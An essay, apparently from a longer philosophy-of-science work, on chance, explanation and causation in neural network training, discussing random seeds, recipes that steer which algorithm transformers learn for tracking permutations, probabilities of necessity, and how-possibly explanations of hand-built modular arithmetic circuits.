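In *Chance, Determinism, and Unsettledness*, Eagle (2019) describes the dispute over possibility as a stalemate. Both sides agree that whatever has a chance of happening must be possible, but each takes "possible" in the sense that supports its conclusion.

Eagle (2011), in *Deterministic Chance*, had earlier proposed connecting chance with ability instead. Saying that a coin can land heads but has no chance of landing heads sounds contradictory, and the simplest explanation is that something has a chance above zero of doing a thing if and only if it can do it. What "can" happen depends on context, and Eagle argues that the same is true of "chance".

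This helps with the sentence about the recipe. "Recipe *R* can yield A" is true, because 70 per cent of seeds yield A. "The run of *R* with seed 17 can yield A" is false in any context where we hold the seed and the machine constant. If chance follows ability, the recipe had a chance of yielding A and the run had none, and these claims are compatible because they are about different things. However, Eagle grants that his principle only separates zero from non-zero chances. It doesn't explain why the recipe's chance of yielding B should be 0.3.

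Eagle's 2019 paper raises a further problem. If an outcome still has some chance of happening, it can't already be settled that it won't happen. When someone enters a labyrinth at 11:00, her chance of reaching the centre by noon changes over time, and it becomes 1 when she gets there at 11:49 because the matter is then settled. Eagle thinks defenders of deterministic chance can resist an argument based on this idea, but that they may have to give up more than they did to resist the older arguments.

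For a training run, the idea suggests looking at how the seed is chosen. Suppose a device based on radioactive decay picks it, with each seed equally likely. Before the pick, B has a 0.3 chance that even Schaffer could accept, since standard quantum mechanics treats decay as indeterministic. After the pick, the outcome is fixed. If a person instead types 17 out of habit, there may never have been such a chance. The training is the same in both cases, so this kind of chance comes from the choice of seed, not the training.

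### Neither chance nor ignorance

Lyon also rejects the view that a probability like 0.3, if it isn't a chance, only measures what the researcher doesn't know. He points out that the standard statistical explanation of why an ice cube melted in warm water gives a small probability to its staying frozen, although we already know that it melted. So the probability can't represent our present ignorance. Similarly, a researcher who has examined the network from seed 17 knows that it has B, and she can still truly report that 30 per cent of seeds lead to B.

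According to Lyon, Schaffer answers that the probability doesn't explain the melting. On Schaffer's view, the melting has one real explanation, a complicated process whose details we can only guess at, and the probability measures our uncertainty about that process. Lyon replies that this confuses two uses of probability. "An asteroid probably killed the dinosaurs" expresses uncertainty about which explanation is correct, without assigning a probability to the dinosaurs having survived. The explanation of the melting does assign a probability to the ice cube not melting, even though we know it melted.

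Lyon therefore introduces a third kind of probability, counterfactual probability, which is objective and measures how robust an outcome is. An outcome is more robust the more widely it would still have occurred if conditions had been somewhat different. It is a fact about the ice cube that the exact arrangement of its molecules hardly matters to the outcome.

This describes *P*_R(B) better than the accounts of chance do. For an ice cube, one has to decide which other conditions to consider and how to weigh them. Lyon suggests using a measure of how similar the alternatives are to what actually happened, but leaves the details for later work. For a recipe, the alternatives are the other seeds, and we can count them. Someone might still ask why the alternatives should be seeds rather than small changes to the learning rate or another model of processor. Those alternatives would give different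 numbers, each an objective answer to a different question.

### Why habits in choosing seeds rarely matter

Researchers rarely draw their seeds at random. They use 0, 42 or 1337 out of habit, or count up from 1. The proportion of B networks they observe may therefore differ from the proportion among all seeds. The method of arbitrary functions, which goes back to Johannes von Kries and Henri Poincaré, helps show when the two will differ.

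Gallow illustrates the method with a wheel that has 36 pockets, alternately black and red. If the wheel starts at speed *V* and slows down at a constant rate *δ*, it turns through *V*² ÷ 2*δ* degrees before it stops. It lands on black if it turns between 0 and 10 degrees, on red between 10 and 20, and so on. With *δ* at 50 degrees per second squared, a speed of 301 degrees per second turns the wheel through 906 degrees, which gives black. A speed of 303 gives red, and 304 gives black again. Because such small changes in speed change the color, almost any spinner whose speeds are smoothly spread will get black about half the time.

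Strevens, in *Probability Out Of Determinism*, calls such a process microconstant, because the proportion of starting conditions that lead to a given outcome, which he calls the strike ratio, is the same in every small range. A probability also requires the starting conditions to be macroperiodic, which means that their spread is nearly flat over small ranges. If a croupier's speeds all fell within the narrow black bands, the wheel would nearly always stop on black. Strevens therefore defines a probability in a deterministic system by three conditions: the process is microconstant, the starting conditions in nearly all long series of trials are macroperiodic, and they would still have been macroperiodic if people had carried out the trials somewhat differently.

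The one-weight network with *h* = 0.2 is not microconstant in its starting weight, because it has only one boundary. But a good random number generator gives neighbouring seeds unrelated starting weights. If the starting weights have a standard deviation of 1, close to 58 per cent of the seeds in any block of a few thousand consecutive seeds will give a weight above the boundary. The generator mixes outcomes across neighbouring seeds, much as a fast spin mixes them across neighbouring speeds of the wheel. A researcher who uses seeds 0 to 99 can therefore expect about as much sampling error as with 100 random seeds.

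Favourite seeds are another matter, because a preference for 42 is a spike and not a smooth spread. Let *h*(*s*) be the share of researchers who choose seed *s*, and let *b*(*s*) be 1 if that seed leads to B and 0 if it doesn't. The share of their runs that end with B is

*F* = Σ_*s* *h*(*s*) *b*(*s*)

If we average *F* over all the ways in which the B seeds could be scattered among the seeds, we get *P*_R(B). The standard deviation is about

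√(*P*_R(B) × (1 − *P*_R(B)) × Σ_*s* *h*(*s*)²)

Suppose that 30 per cent of researchers use seed 42, 20 per cent use 0, 10 per cent use 1337, and the rest are spread over thousands of other seeds. The squares of these shares then sum to about 0.14, and the standard deviation is 0.17. We would learn about as much from a thousand runs of one recipe as from seven different seeds. So habit can make the result for a single recipe very unreliable without biasing it.

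Over many recipes, these errors tend to cancel out. A seed's starting weights depend on the size of the network, so changing the width reshuffles which seeds lead to B. If researchers used seed 42 for a hundred different recipes, and 30 per cent of seeds led to B under each recipe, they could expect about 30 networks with B.

Habit does cause a systematic error when the choice of seed is connected with the outcome. A poor random number generator can create such a connection. One simple, once-common generator multiplies the seed by 16,807, divides by 2,147,483,647 and keeps the remainder, which it then scales to a number between 0 and 1. Seed 42 gives 0.0003 as its first number and seed 1337 gives 0.01. Every seed up to 63,886 gives a first number below one half, although exactly half of all seeds give one above it. If a recipe led to B only when the first number was above one half, half of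 all seeds would lead to B, but researchers who used 0, 42, 1337 or their house numbers would never see it, because those seeds are all too small. Better generators scramble the seed before they use it, and training rarely depends so strongly on one number.

A more likely cause is tuning. Suppose a researcher wants a network with B and tries ten versions of her recipe, always with seed 42. If 30 per cent of seeds lead to B for each version, the probability that at least one version gives B with seed 42 is about 97 per cent (1 − 0.7¹⁰), provided that each change to the recipe reshuffles which seeds lead to B. If she publishes that version and the seed, everyone who repeats her run will get B, although 70 per cent of seeds for that version lead to A.

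### Predictable pseudo-random numbers

The generator in the last example belongs to a family called linear congruential generators. Each number follows from the one before it:

*x*_{*t*+1} = (*a* *x*_*t* + *c*) mod *m*

With *a* = 12, *c* = 7 and *m* = 101, a sequence that starts at 5 continues with 67, 3, 43 and 18. Someone who knows only that *m* is 101 can work out the rest from the first three numbers. The differences between them are 62 and −64, which is 37 modulo 101. Multiplying 62 by *a* must give 37 modulo 101, so *a* is 12 and *c* is therefore 7. Researchers have trained transformers to predict sequences like these, including ones with values of *a* and *c* that the network had not seen in training.

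The random numbers in a training run are therefore unlike the decay of a uranium nucleus, which could not be predicted from any earlier fact. Someone who saw the first few starting weights might be able to work out the rest and the order of the batches. This supports Schaffer's view that a seeded run involves no chance, but it adds little to his case, since the seed already fixes the whole sequence whether or not anyone can find the pattern.

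Predicting the random numbers is also not the same as predicting the mechanism, which may still require running the training.

A learnable pattern in the generator's output distorts *P*_R(B) only if training responds to that pattern, as in the imaginary recipe that depends on the first number. Otherwise the seeds act like a very large sample of possible starting conditions. With 4.3 billion seeds and a share of 0.3, the share would typically differ by about 0.000007 from the share under truly random numbers. Replacing the generator with a radioactive source could therefore turn the 30 per cent into a chance that everyone accepts, while hardly changing the number.

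### Explaining a frequency and explaining one run

Whether *P*_R(B) is a chance is a different question from what it explains. The two are easy to confuse because a popular argument for deterministic chance starts from explanation. Emery, in *Chance and Determinism*, illustrates the argument with a gas that spreads through a box. The laws of motion also allow the gas to gather in one half, but we hardly ever see this, and the usual explanation is that it is extremely unlikely. Our beliefs and evidence don't affect how gases behave, so the probability in that explanation must be objective.

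Emery's standard of objectivity excludes even the degrees of belief that a rational person ought to have, because these depend partly on the person's evidence and powers of reasoning. Gallow agrees that the method of arbitrary functions needs some spread of starting conditions, but he takes it from reasonable initial degrees of belief. He holds that the resulting chances depend partly on us and partly on the world, and that they can still explain long-run frequencies, but they would not count as chances by Emery's standard.

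With seeds, we can explain a frequency without settling this dispute. Suppose a researcher runs 100 seeds and finds 28 networks with B. Of all the possible sets of 100 seeds, about 96 per cent contain between 21 and 39 that lead to B. That percentage comes from counting and doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs. If she chose her seeds without regard to their outcomes, we can explain why her count was close to 30 and why another hundred seeds would probably give a similar one. Emery mentions a similar approach in statistical mechanics, which explains the behaviour of gases directly by the relative size of sets of starting states.

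One could instead explain the count of 28 by going through the 100 runs one at a time, as Schaffer would explain why an ice cube melts by its exact initial state. That would fully explain this count, but it would give no reason to expect a similar count from other seeds.

If someone runs every seed, the proportion no longer explains the frequency. The frequency of B among all 4,294,967,296 runs is *P*_R(B) by definition, and a fact can't explain itself. Explaining that frequency requires answering the distribution question.

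Calling the proportion a chance does not settle what it explains about a single run. Glynn thinks a plant's 0.25 chance of having a certain pair of traits can explain well why it has them, although the full physical story might be more satisfying. Strevens treats explaining single outcomes and explaining frequencies as separate problems. Someone who denies that 0.3 is a chance can still accept it as one of Lyon's counterfactual probabilities, which indicate how much the details mattered. For the ice cube, that is most of what we want to know. But most seeds other than 17 would have led to A, so the 0.3 shows that something about this seed mattered without showing what it was.

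## Causal claims about a recipe and causal claims about one run

A researcher who wants more B networks can change the recipe instead of searching for the right seeds. Suppose she adds a preparatory stage of training, and the share of seeds that lead to B rises from 50 to 80 per cent. The new stage makes B more likely, but that doesn't show that it caused any particular network to have B, because half of all seeds lead to B without it.

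Philosophers call the first kind of claim general or type causation, and the second singular, token or actual causation. In *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, Halpern (2015) illustrates the first with "smoking causes lung cancer" and the second with the claim that David got cancer last year because he had smoked for 30 years.

### Two ways to track a shuffle

Both kinds of claim come up in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025), in which Li, Guo and Andreas trained transformers to follow a series of permutations (rearrangements of a fixed set of objects). The network reads a sequence of 100 permutations and has to give the order of the objects after each one. One version has three objects, which can stand in six orders, and another has five, which can stand in 120. One can convert many other tasks, such as evaluating logical expressions, into the five-object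 version.

Suppose three objects start in the order ABC, and the instructions are to swap the first two, then the last two, then the first two again, then the last two again. The order becomes BAC, BCA, CBA and finally CAB. The obvious method is to carry out the instructions one at a time, which would require a transformer to have a layer for each instruction.

The associative algorithm (AA) combines neighbouring instructions instead. The first two swaps together move the first object to the end, and so do the last two. Doing this twice turns ABC into CAB. Each layer doubles the number of instructions combined:

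*h*(*t*, *l*) = *h*(*t* − 2^(*l*−1), *l* − 1) × *h*(*t*, *l* − 1)

where *h*(*t*, *l*) is the combined effect of the 2^*l* instructions up to instruction *t*, and × means "followed by". Seven layers are enough for 100 instructions, because 2⁷ is 128.

The parity-associative algorithm (PAA) first computes the parity of the whole sequence. Every permutation is equivalent to a series of swaps, and its parity is even or odd depending on the number of swaps. The network therefore only has to compute whether the sequence contains an even or odd number of odd permutations, which it can do in a few layers. The example has four swaps, so its parity is even and the final order must be ABC, BCA or CAB. The network then finds which of these is correct by combining neighbouring instructions, much as in AA.

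Li and colleagues used two main tests to tell the algorithms apart. In probing, they trained a simple classifier to read the current order, or only its parity, from the network's activity at each layer. In activation patching, they gave the network two sequences that differed only in the first permutation, a "clean" one and a "corrupted" one. While the network processed the corrupted sequence, they replaced its activity for the first *t* positions at one layer with the activity from the clean sequence. They then measured how far the answer moved towards the clean one:

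NLD = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) ÷ (LD_clean − LD_corrupted)

LD is the log-probability of the clean sequence's answer minus that of the corrupted sequence's answer. The result is 0 if patching has no effect and 1 if it fully restores the clean answer.

| Test | AA networks | PAA networks |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the order from a layer | accuracy rises roughly exponentially with depth | the same |
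| Reading only the parity | impossible, or possible only in the last layer | possible from early intermediate layers |
| Patching | deeper layers require exponentially longer stretches of clean activity | similar, but with a region where patching restores the answer except for its parity |
| Sequences longer than in training | order and parity start to fail at the same length | parity stays correct for longer than the order |

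The trained networks fell into these two groups, and probing and patching gave the same classification for every network. PAA networks also had attention heads that attended mainly to odd permutations. In one three-object PAA network, the strongest such head favoured odd permutations at 90.1 per cent of the sequence lengths tested, compared with 3.3 per cent for the strongest head in an AA network.

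Li and colleagues acknowledge that a network could pass these tests without using exactly the algorithm described, but the tests give evidence against some alternatives, including carrying out the instructions one at a time. A finer criterion would divide the PAA networks further, because different networks grouped the remaining orders differently.

### What made the runs differ

Most of the experiments started from the pretrained Pythia model with 160 million weights. Even among runs that differed only in the order of the training sequences, some networks learned AA and others PAA.

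The difference appeared early in training. AA networks improved on parity and on the full order together, while PAA networks first learned parity for all 100 positions and then the order. In later experiments, Li and colleagues therefore classified networks after 10,000 steps, about 7 per cent of a full run, by how their accuracy fell with sequence length. This saved a lot of computing, but the proportions they report rest on this early sign and not on the full set of tests.

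They compared two model families in several sizes, with up to 12 data orders. GPT-2 models split roughly evenly between AA and PAA, whether or not they were pretrained. Pythia models tended to learn AA when starting from pretrained weights and PAA when starting from random ones. Model size made little difference.

The team then tried to steer the outcome by adding a training stage before the permutation task. In one version, networks learned to predict the next symbol in documents of 100 symbols, each symbol standing for a permutation of three objects. A topic model generated the documents, so each document mixed a few topics, and each topic favoured certain symbols. In another version, networks learned to predict only the parity of a sequence.

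| Added stage | Starting weights | Mechanism after the permutation task |
|---|---|---|
| Next symbol in topic-model documents | random | always AA |
| Parity | random | PAA |
| Parity | pretrained Pythia | consistently PAA instead of AA |
| Next symbol in random sequences (control) | – | proportions unchanged |

The control used the same symbols but drew each one at random, so there was no pattern to learn. It shows that extra training on these symbols is not enough to change the outcome. The patterns in the topic-model documents must matter, but the experiment doesn't show which feature of the documents is responsible. A second set of topics had the same effect.

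Only some changes to the curriculum (the planned sequence of training tasks) had an effect. The team expected that starting with short sequences and gradually lengthening them would favour AA, because parity might be less useful for short sequences. Of five GPT-2 models trained this way, two learned AA and three learned PAA.

### From a general claim to a single network

These are good grounds for the general claims that parity training promotes PAA and topic-model training promotes AA. In a 2003 book, James Woodward argued that, roughly, one variable causes another if intervening on the first would change the second or its probability. Li and colleagues intervened on the curriculum, and the proportions changed.

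A general causal claim can be true even if it has no instances, so it is more than a summary of singular claims. Hitchcock (1995), in *The Mishap at Reichenbach Fall*, points out that eating a kilogram of uranium-235 causes death, although nobody has died that way. A curriculum could likewise promote PAA even if nobody had used it. A singular claim, by contrast, is true only if both the cause and the effect occurred.

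Ellery Eells argued in 1991 that the two kinds of claim are almost independent, so that we can infer very little about one from the other. Hitchcock discusses an example by I. J. Good that seems to support this. Moriarty is about to push a boulder off a cliff, with a 90 per cent chance of killing Sherlock Holmes below. Watson gets to the boulder first but can't see Holmes, so he pushes it in a random direction. This reduces the chance of killing Holmes to 10 per cent, but the boulder kills him anyway. Watson's push seems to have caused Holmes's death, even though pushes like it prevent deaths.

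Hitchcock replies that the two claims make comparisons with different alternatives. Watson's push made Holmes's death less likely than Moriarty's push would have, but more likely than if nobody had pushed the boulder. Both comparisons make sense for this push and for pushes in general. Suppose similarly that no seeds lead to B without a curriculum, 10 per cent do with a mild curriculum and 90 per cent do with a strong one. A network that has B after the mild curriculum has it because of the curriculum, compared with having none, and despite the curriculum's mildness, compared with having the strong one.

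This removes the apparent conflict, but it is too lenient as a test of single cases in seeded training. As with weight decay, a new recipe can raise the probability of B without making the difference for a particular B network, because that network's seed might lead to B under the old recipe too.

Eells had a separate theory of singular causation, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singular Causation and the Evolution of Probabilities in Time*. The theory is based on how the probability of the effect changes around the time of the supposed cause. An outcome happens *because of* an event if the outcome's probability is higher shortly after the event than shortly before and stays higher until the outcome occurs. It happens *despite* the event if its probability drops and then only gradually recovers.

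A branching experiment can measure such changes. In the invented example from the number-comparison task, the share of copies that ended up with B rose from 50 to 90 per cent in the first 1,000 steps and then stayed high. By Eells's test, the network has B because of something that happened in those steps, such as the particular batches it received.

The test works less well for a planned stage of training. If every copy goes through the stage, the share measured just before it already includes the stage's effect, so the share measured just after it will be the same on average over many runs. To detect the effect, the researcher has to continue some copies without the stage, which again compares the actual recipe with an alternative, as Hitchcock recommends.

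### How many seeds switch

Recipe Y is recipe X plus the added stage. X leads to B for 50 per cent of seeds, and Y leads to B for 80 per cent. All other seeds lead to A. We can't tell from these totals how many seeds the added stage changes from A to B. At least 30 in 100 must change, but as many as 50 could if 20 others change from B to A.

| What a seed leads to (per 100 seeds) | Fewest switches | Unrelated outcomes | Most switches |
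|---|---|---|---|
| B under both recipes | 50 | 40 | 30 |
| A under X, B under Y | 30 | 40 | 50 |
| B under X, A under Y | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| A under both recipes | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Share of Y's B networks that would have had A under X | 37.5% | 50% | 62.5% |

Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, call the share in the last row the probability of necessity (PN). It is the probability that the effect would not have occurred without the cause, given that both did occur. When nothing influences both the choice of recipe and the outcome, their limits are

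max(0, *P*_Y(B) − *P*_X(B)) ÷ *P*_Y(B) ≤ PN ≤ min(*P*_Y(B), 1 − *P*_X(B)) ÷ *P*_Y(B)

which gives 0.3 ÷ 0.8 = 37.5 per cent and 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 62.5 per cent. No statistical method can narrow this range using the two totals alone. The calculation also assumes that we know the true shares. If the 50 and 80 per cent came from 100 runs of each recipe, sampling error could move the lower limit by about 14 points either way.

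A related quantity, the probability of sufficiency, is the share of seeds leading to A under X that lead to B under Y. Here it is between 60 and 100 per cent. Tian and Pearl associate necessity with singular causation, because it concerns a particular event, and sufficiency with the general tendency of one kind of event to produce another.

When a recipe always produces the same mechanism, the upper and lower limits on how often it was necessary are equal. Every GPT-2 model that started from random weights learned AA after the topic-model stage, but about half of such models learn AA without it. So the stage made the difference for only about half of these networks, even though it worked every time. Without the stage, Pythia models that start from random weights tend to learn PAA, so it probably did make the difference for most of them.

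Courts face the same problem when someone who used a product falls ill. According to Tian and Pearl, courts have often held a defendant responsible only if exposure more than doubled the risk, because the probability that exposure was necessary for the illness must then be above one half. Recipe Y makes B only 1.6 times as likely, so it would fail this test even if the stage were necessary for 62.5 per cent of its B networks.

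In medicine, narrowing the range usually takes indirect evidence. Tian and Pearl imagine a lawsuit about a drug. In a trial, 16 in 1,000 people die with the drug and 14 in 1,000 without it, so the lower limit on the probability that the drug caused a given user's death is 12.5 per cent. But among people who choose for themselves, 2 of 1,000 users and 28 of 1,000 non-users die. The trial implies that 28 of these 2,000 people would have died if none had taken the drug. The 28 non-users who died account for all of those deaths, so both users who died would have survived without the drug.

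Doctors need arguments like this because they can't treat the same patient twice from the same starting state. A researcher, however, can run the same 100 seeds under both recipes and see which row of the table each seed belongs to. Tian and Pearl note that predictions about what an action would change assume that background conditions stay constant. That assumption holds only approximately for patients, but a fully specified recipe can meet it exactly.

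Li and colleagues compared proportions and do not report matching seeds across curricula. Their results therefore support the general claims but do not show which networks had their outcome changed by an added stage.

A paired experiment could also show that the added stage turns some B seeds into A seeds. There is little reason to rule this out, since changing a single weight can alter the result of training. If the stage never did this, the probability of necessity would be exactly 37.5 per cent. Epidemiologists often make the equivalent assumption that a harmful exposure never protects anyone.

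Seeds that switch in the wrong direction raise doubts even about the general claim. Eells required a cause to raise the probability of its effect in every background context. If each seed counts as a context, a single seed that switches from B to A makes "Y promotes B" false by this standard. John Dupré's weaker requirement, that a cause should raise the probability of its effect across a fair sample of contexts, is closer to what researchers usually mean.

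Sensitivity to small changes also makes single switches hard to interpret. Suppose that almost any change to a run has the same effect as choosing a new seed. The pairs will then match the middle column of the table, and half of the networks that had B under recipe Y will have A when rerun under X. But 20 per cent of them would also have A if she kept recipe Y and multiplied one starting weight by 1.001. The paired experiment therefore needs a control with an irrelevant change, as interventions on starting weights do.

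### When the same seed means a different start

Using the same seed number under two recipes doesn't guarantee the same random choices. If the added stage shuffles its examples with the same random number generator as the main stage, it will use up some of the random numbers, and the main stage will receive its data in a different order. The researcher can prevent this by giving each stage its own generator, or by saving the starting weights and the data order in a file.

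That remedy is unavailable when the recipes differ in model size, because the same seed then gives unrelated starting weights, as Zhao and colleagues note. The six-layer network from seed 17 corresponds no more closely to the three-layer network from seed 17 than to any other three-layer network. One could copy the small network's starting weights into part of the large one, but the answer might depend on which part one chose and how one filled the rest.

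The limits of 37.5 and 62.5 per cent would hold for any pairing of the small and large networks, since they depend only on the two totals, but there is no reason to prefer one pairing to another. Comparisons between architectures have the same problem. Pythia models that start from random weights are more likely to learn PAA than GPT-2 models that do, which supports a general claim about the two architectures. But it is unclear what it would mean to say that a particular Pythia network would have had AA if it had been a GPT-2.

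### Networks that would have had the mechanism anyway

Rerunning a seed applies what lawyers call the but-for test, which a cause passes if the effect would not have occurred without it. Halpern uses a well-known example to show that something can fail this test and still be a cause. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and shatters it. Her throw caused the bottle to shatter, even though Billy's rock would have shattered it if she hadn't thrown.

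Halpern's definition of an actual cause modifies earlier ones that he developed with Judea Pearl. It has three conditions:

1. The cause and the effect both occurred.
2. There is a set of other variables (possibly empty) such that, if they had kept their actual values and the cause had been different, the effect would not have occurred.
3. The cause contains nothing superfluous.

In the example, Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If we hold that fact constant and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle stays whole, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because Suzy's rock shatters the bottle whether or not he throws.

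Something similar could happen in training. Suppose that an early stage gives a network a parity circuit, and that the main training would have produced such a circuit if the early stage hadn't. Let *S* be 1 if the recipe includes the early stage, *E* be 1 if a circuit forms in that stage, and *L* be 1 if one forms later. Then

*E* = *S*, *L* = 1 − *E*, PAA = max(*E*, *L*)

In the actual run, *S* and *E* are 1 and *L* is 0. Without the early stage, *L* would be 1 and the network would still have PAA, so rerunning the seed without that stage shows no switch. But if we remove the early stage and hold *L* at 0, the network doesn't have PAA. By Halpern's definition, the early stage therefore caused this network to have PAA.

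One could try this experiment by removing the early stage and penalizing any sign of parity in the network's early layers during the main training. Li and colleagues did the reverse. They added a loss term that encouraged an early layer to encode parity, and the networks consistently learned PAA.

In another run, the network might lose its first parity circuit and develop a new one during the main training. This network would also have PAA with or without the early stage, but here the early stage would not be a cause. We could tell this run from the previous one by its checkpoints but not by paired reruns. Tian and Pearl likewise consider probabilities of necessity and sufficiency too crude for processes with several stages, because the intermediate steps matter.

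If a seed switches when the researcher removes the early stage, the stage was a cause under all three versions of the Halpern–Pearl definition. If the seed doesn't switch, whether the stage was a cause depends on which variables the causal model includes. A model with only *S* and PAA has nothing to hold constant, so the early stage would not count as a cause. Halpern accepts that causes are relative to a model. He also doubts that anyone can prove a definition of causation right, and thinks the best one can do is show that it is useful.

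*Mathematical Explanations* (2024) adapts the definition to a contrastive form, which fits claims about training such as "recipe Y rather than X caused this network to have B rather than A". *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) mentions Beckers's extension of it to nondeterministic models, which would suit training runs on hardware where rounding varies.

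### Whether the seed is a cause or a label

Suppose seed 17 leads to B under some recipe and seed 18 leads to A. By the but-for test, choosing seed 17 rather than 18 caused the network to have B. But the seed affects the network only through the starting weights, the data order and any other random choices. Someone who had saved all of these could train the same network without the seed. With a different random number generator, seed 17 would produce different starting weights and a different data order, and might lead to A.

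The seed is therefore a cause, but it works like a shelf mark in a library. If someone orders a book by its shelf mark and the book changes their mind, the shelf mark is part of the causal history, but we have to know what was in the book to explain the change.

Seeds are also of little use in general claims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022) distinguishes causation between events from influence between variables, such as the influence of the amount of water a plant gets on its height. More water may make the plant taller, up to a point. The seed's value influences the mechanism too, but with a good random number generator, that influence follows no such pattern.

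To find a more informative cause, the researcher has to separate the random choices that the seed determines. She can start by training one network with seed 17's initial weights and seed 18's data order, and another with the reverse, while holding all other random choices constant.

| Weights from 17, order from 18 | Weights from 18, order from 17 | What made the difference |
|---|---|---|
| B | A | the starting weights |
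| A | B | the data order |
| A | A | both, since B needed seed 17's weights and its order |
| B | B | either, since each was enough for B |

In the last case, neither the weights nor the order passes the but-for test alone, because replacing only one still produces B. Replacing both produces A. Under Halpern's definition, the weights and the order together are the cause, and each is part of it.

This explains only the difference between two runs. For the recipe as a whole, she could combine ten sets of starting weights with ten data orders and train all 100 networks. If the rows of this grid are the starting weights and the columns are the data orders, the variation in outcomes divides into three parts:

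*p*(1 − *p*) = *V*_W + *V*_D + *V*_WD

Here *p* is the overall share of B, *V*_W is the variance of the row shares, *V*_D is the variance of the column shares, and *V*_WD is the remaining variance, which comes from particular combinations of weights and order. Suppose five sets of weights lead to B with nine of the ten orders, the other five lead to B with only one, and every order leads to B with five of the ten sets of weights. The total variance is then 0.25. The starting weights alone account for 0.16 of it, the data order alone for none, and combinations of the two for 0.09.

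Varying only one factor can be misleading. Li and colleagues showed that the data order can change the mechanism when everything else is the same, but the starting weights may matter too. Suppose a recipe leads to B only when a certain sign in the starting weights matches a certain feature of the first batches, and that any given starting weights match half of the data orders, and vice versa. Every row and column of a large grid would then contain about 50 per cent B networks, so *V*_W and *V*_D would both be close to zero. A researcher who varied only one of the two factors would find both mechanisms and might conclude that this factor decides the outcome. The explanation of any one network would have to mention whether its starting weights matched its first batches.

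## Catalogues of alternative solutions as how-possibly explanations

A researcher who asks why a run led to B rather than A already knows that both are possible. Studies of small networks have catalogued such possibilities, listing different ways a network can solve a task. Some entries describe mechanisms found in trained networks, and others are designs worked out on paper. Many are how-possibly explanations, and philosophers disagree about whether such explanations explain anything.

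### What a how-possibly explanation explains

William Dray introduced how-possibly explanations in a 1957 book about explanation in history. In his example, a radio commentator reports that a baseball player has caught a ball near the top of a twenty-foot fence. Listeners are puzzled because nobody can jump that high. Then they learn that the player had climbed a ladder to the scorer's platform. The ladder removes the reason for thinking that he couldn't have caught the ball, though it doesn't show that he had to. Dray considered this a complete answer to "How could that happen?" rather than an unfinished answer to "Why did it happen?"

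Carl Craver later used the term for something weaker. In his 2006 and 2007 work on neuroscience, a how-possibly model is a loosely constrained conjecture about how some set of parts could produce a phenomenon. A how-actually model describes the parts and activities that do produce it, and how-plausibly models lie in between. Craver thinks how-possibly models can help scientists search for a mechanism but don't explain the phenomenon, however well they reproduce it.

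Patrick Forber (2010) defended how-possibly explanation as a separate kind of explanation in evolutionary biology. A global how-possibly explanation shows that a process such as natural selection could produce a certain outcome in an idealized population. A local one shows that the process could have produced the outcome in a particular population, given what biologists know about that population.

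Alisa Bokulich (2014) argued that the same model can give a how-actually or a how-possibly explanation, depending on how abstractly we describe what it explains. Her example is tiger bush, vegetation that grows in stripes in some dry regions. Scientists may have good evidence that the stripes form because plants help their close neighbours get water and compete with more distant ones, but still be unsure which physical process moves the water. A model of one candidate process then shows only how the stripes could form.

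Philippe Verreault-Julien (2019) distinguishes how-actually from how-possibly explanations by the claims they support. A how-actually explanation supports a claim of the form "*p* because *q*", and a how-possibly explanation supports "possibly, *p* because *q*".

Much of the disagreement disappears once we specify the fact to be explained. A subtraction circuit on paper explains how a network of this kind could compare numbers. Craver is right that it doesn't explain how the network from seed 17 compares them, because that network may work differently.

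It is still disputed whether an answer to a how-possibly question counts as an explanation. Dray's example makes a good case that it does when there was a real reason to think the phenomenon impossible. The Pizza algorithm met this condition. The Clock algorithm needs multiplication, so it was puzzling that networks with constant attention could do modular addition at all, and the Pizza algorithm showed how they could. Without such a puzzle, a possible mechanism is closer to a suggestion than an explanation.

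### Expressible, reachable and actual solutions

"Possible" can mean different things for a network, and evidence for one of them may not be evidence for another.

| Grade of possibility | Condition for mechanism type *m* | Sufficient evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Expressible in an architecture | some setting of the weights gives a network with *m* | hand-built weights that work |
| Reachable under recipe *R* | *P*_R(*m*) > 0 | one network trained with *R* that has *m* |
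| Actual in the network from seed *s* | *M*(*T*(*R*,*s*)) = *m* | tests on that network |

A mechanism that is actual in some network is also reachable under that network's recipe, and a reachable mechanism is also expressible. Neither inference works in reverse.

Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, proved that one solution is expressible by writing down the weights. His network has two layers and squares the input to each neuron. For inputs *a* and *b* and modulus *p*, neuron *k* computes

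(cos(2π*ka*/*p* + *φ*₁) + cos(2π*kb*/*p* + *φ*₂))²

Multiplying out the square gives several waves, one of which is cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b*)/*p* + *φ*₁ + *φ*₂). The neuron's output weight for each answer *c* is cos(2π*kc*/*p* + *φ*₃). If the shifts obey the rule *φ*₁ + *φ*₂ = *φ*₃, they cancel in one part of the neuron's contribution:

½ cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/*p*)

These waves all peak at the correct answer and largely cancel at other answers, as in the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. The remaining waves keep random shifts, so they also nearly cancel if the network is wide enough.

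This design involved no training. Gromov then trained networks with two different optimizers, and their weights were also waves, with *φ*₁ + *φ*₂ − *φ*₃ clustered around zero. Training can therefore reach the solution, at least approximately. The trained networks improve on the design because training adjusts the shifts so that the unwanted waves cancel better than they would with random shifts.

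Multiplication went the other way. Gromov's networks learned to multiply modulo *p*, which proved that a solution was expressible, but he couldn't write one down. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) supplies one by turning multiplication into addition. Modulo 7, for example, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. Since 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴, their product is 3⁶, which is 1. A network that relabels the numbers by their powers can reuse the design for addition. (It has to treat zero separately.)

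Networks seem able to represent some solutions that training cannot reach. The same paper combines hand-built networks, one for each term of a formula and another to add the results. The combination gets every answer right for formulas such as 2*a*⁴*b* + *a*²*b*² + 3*ab*³ modulo 97, which ordinary training apparently fails to learn. Trained two-layer networks did get all the held-out examples right for (4*a* + *b*²)³ modulo 97. With the term *ab* added to this formula, accuracy on held-out examples fell to 2.27 per cent, although the network still got every training example right.

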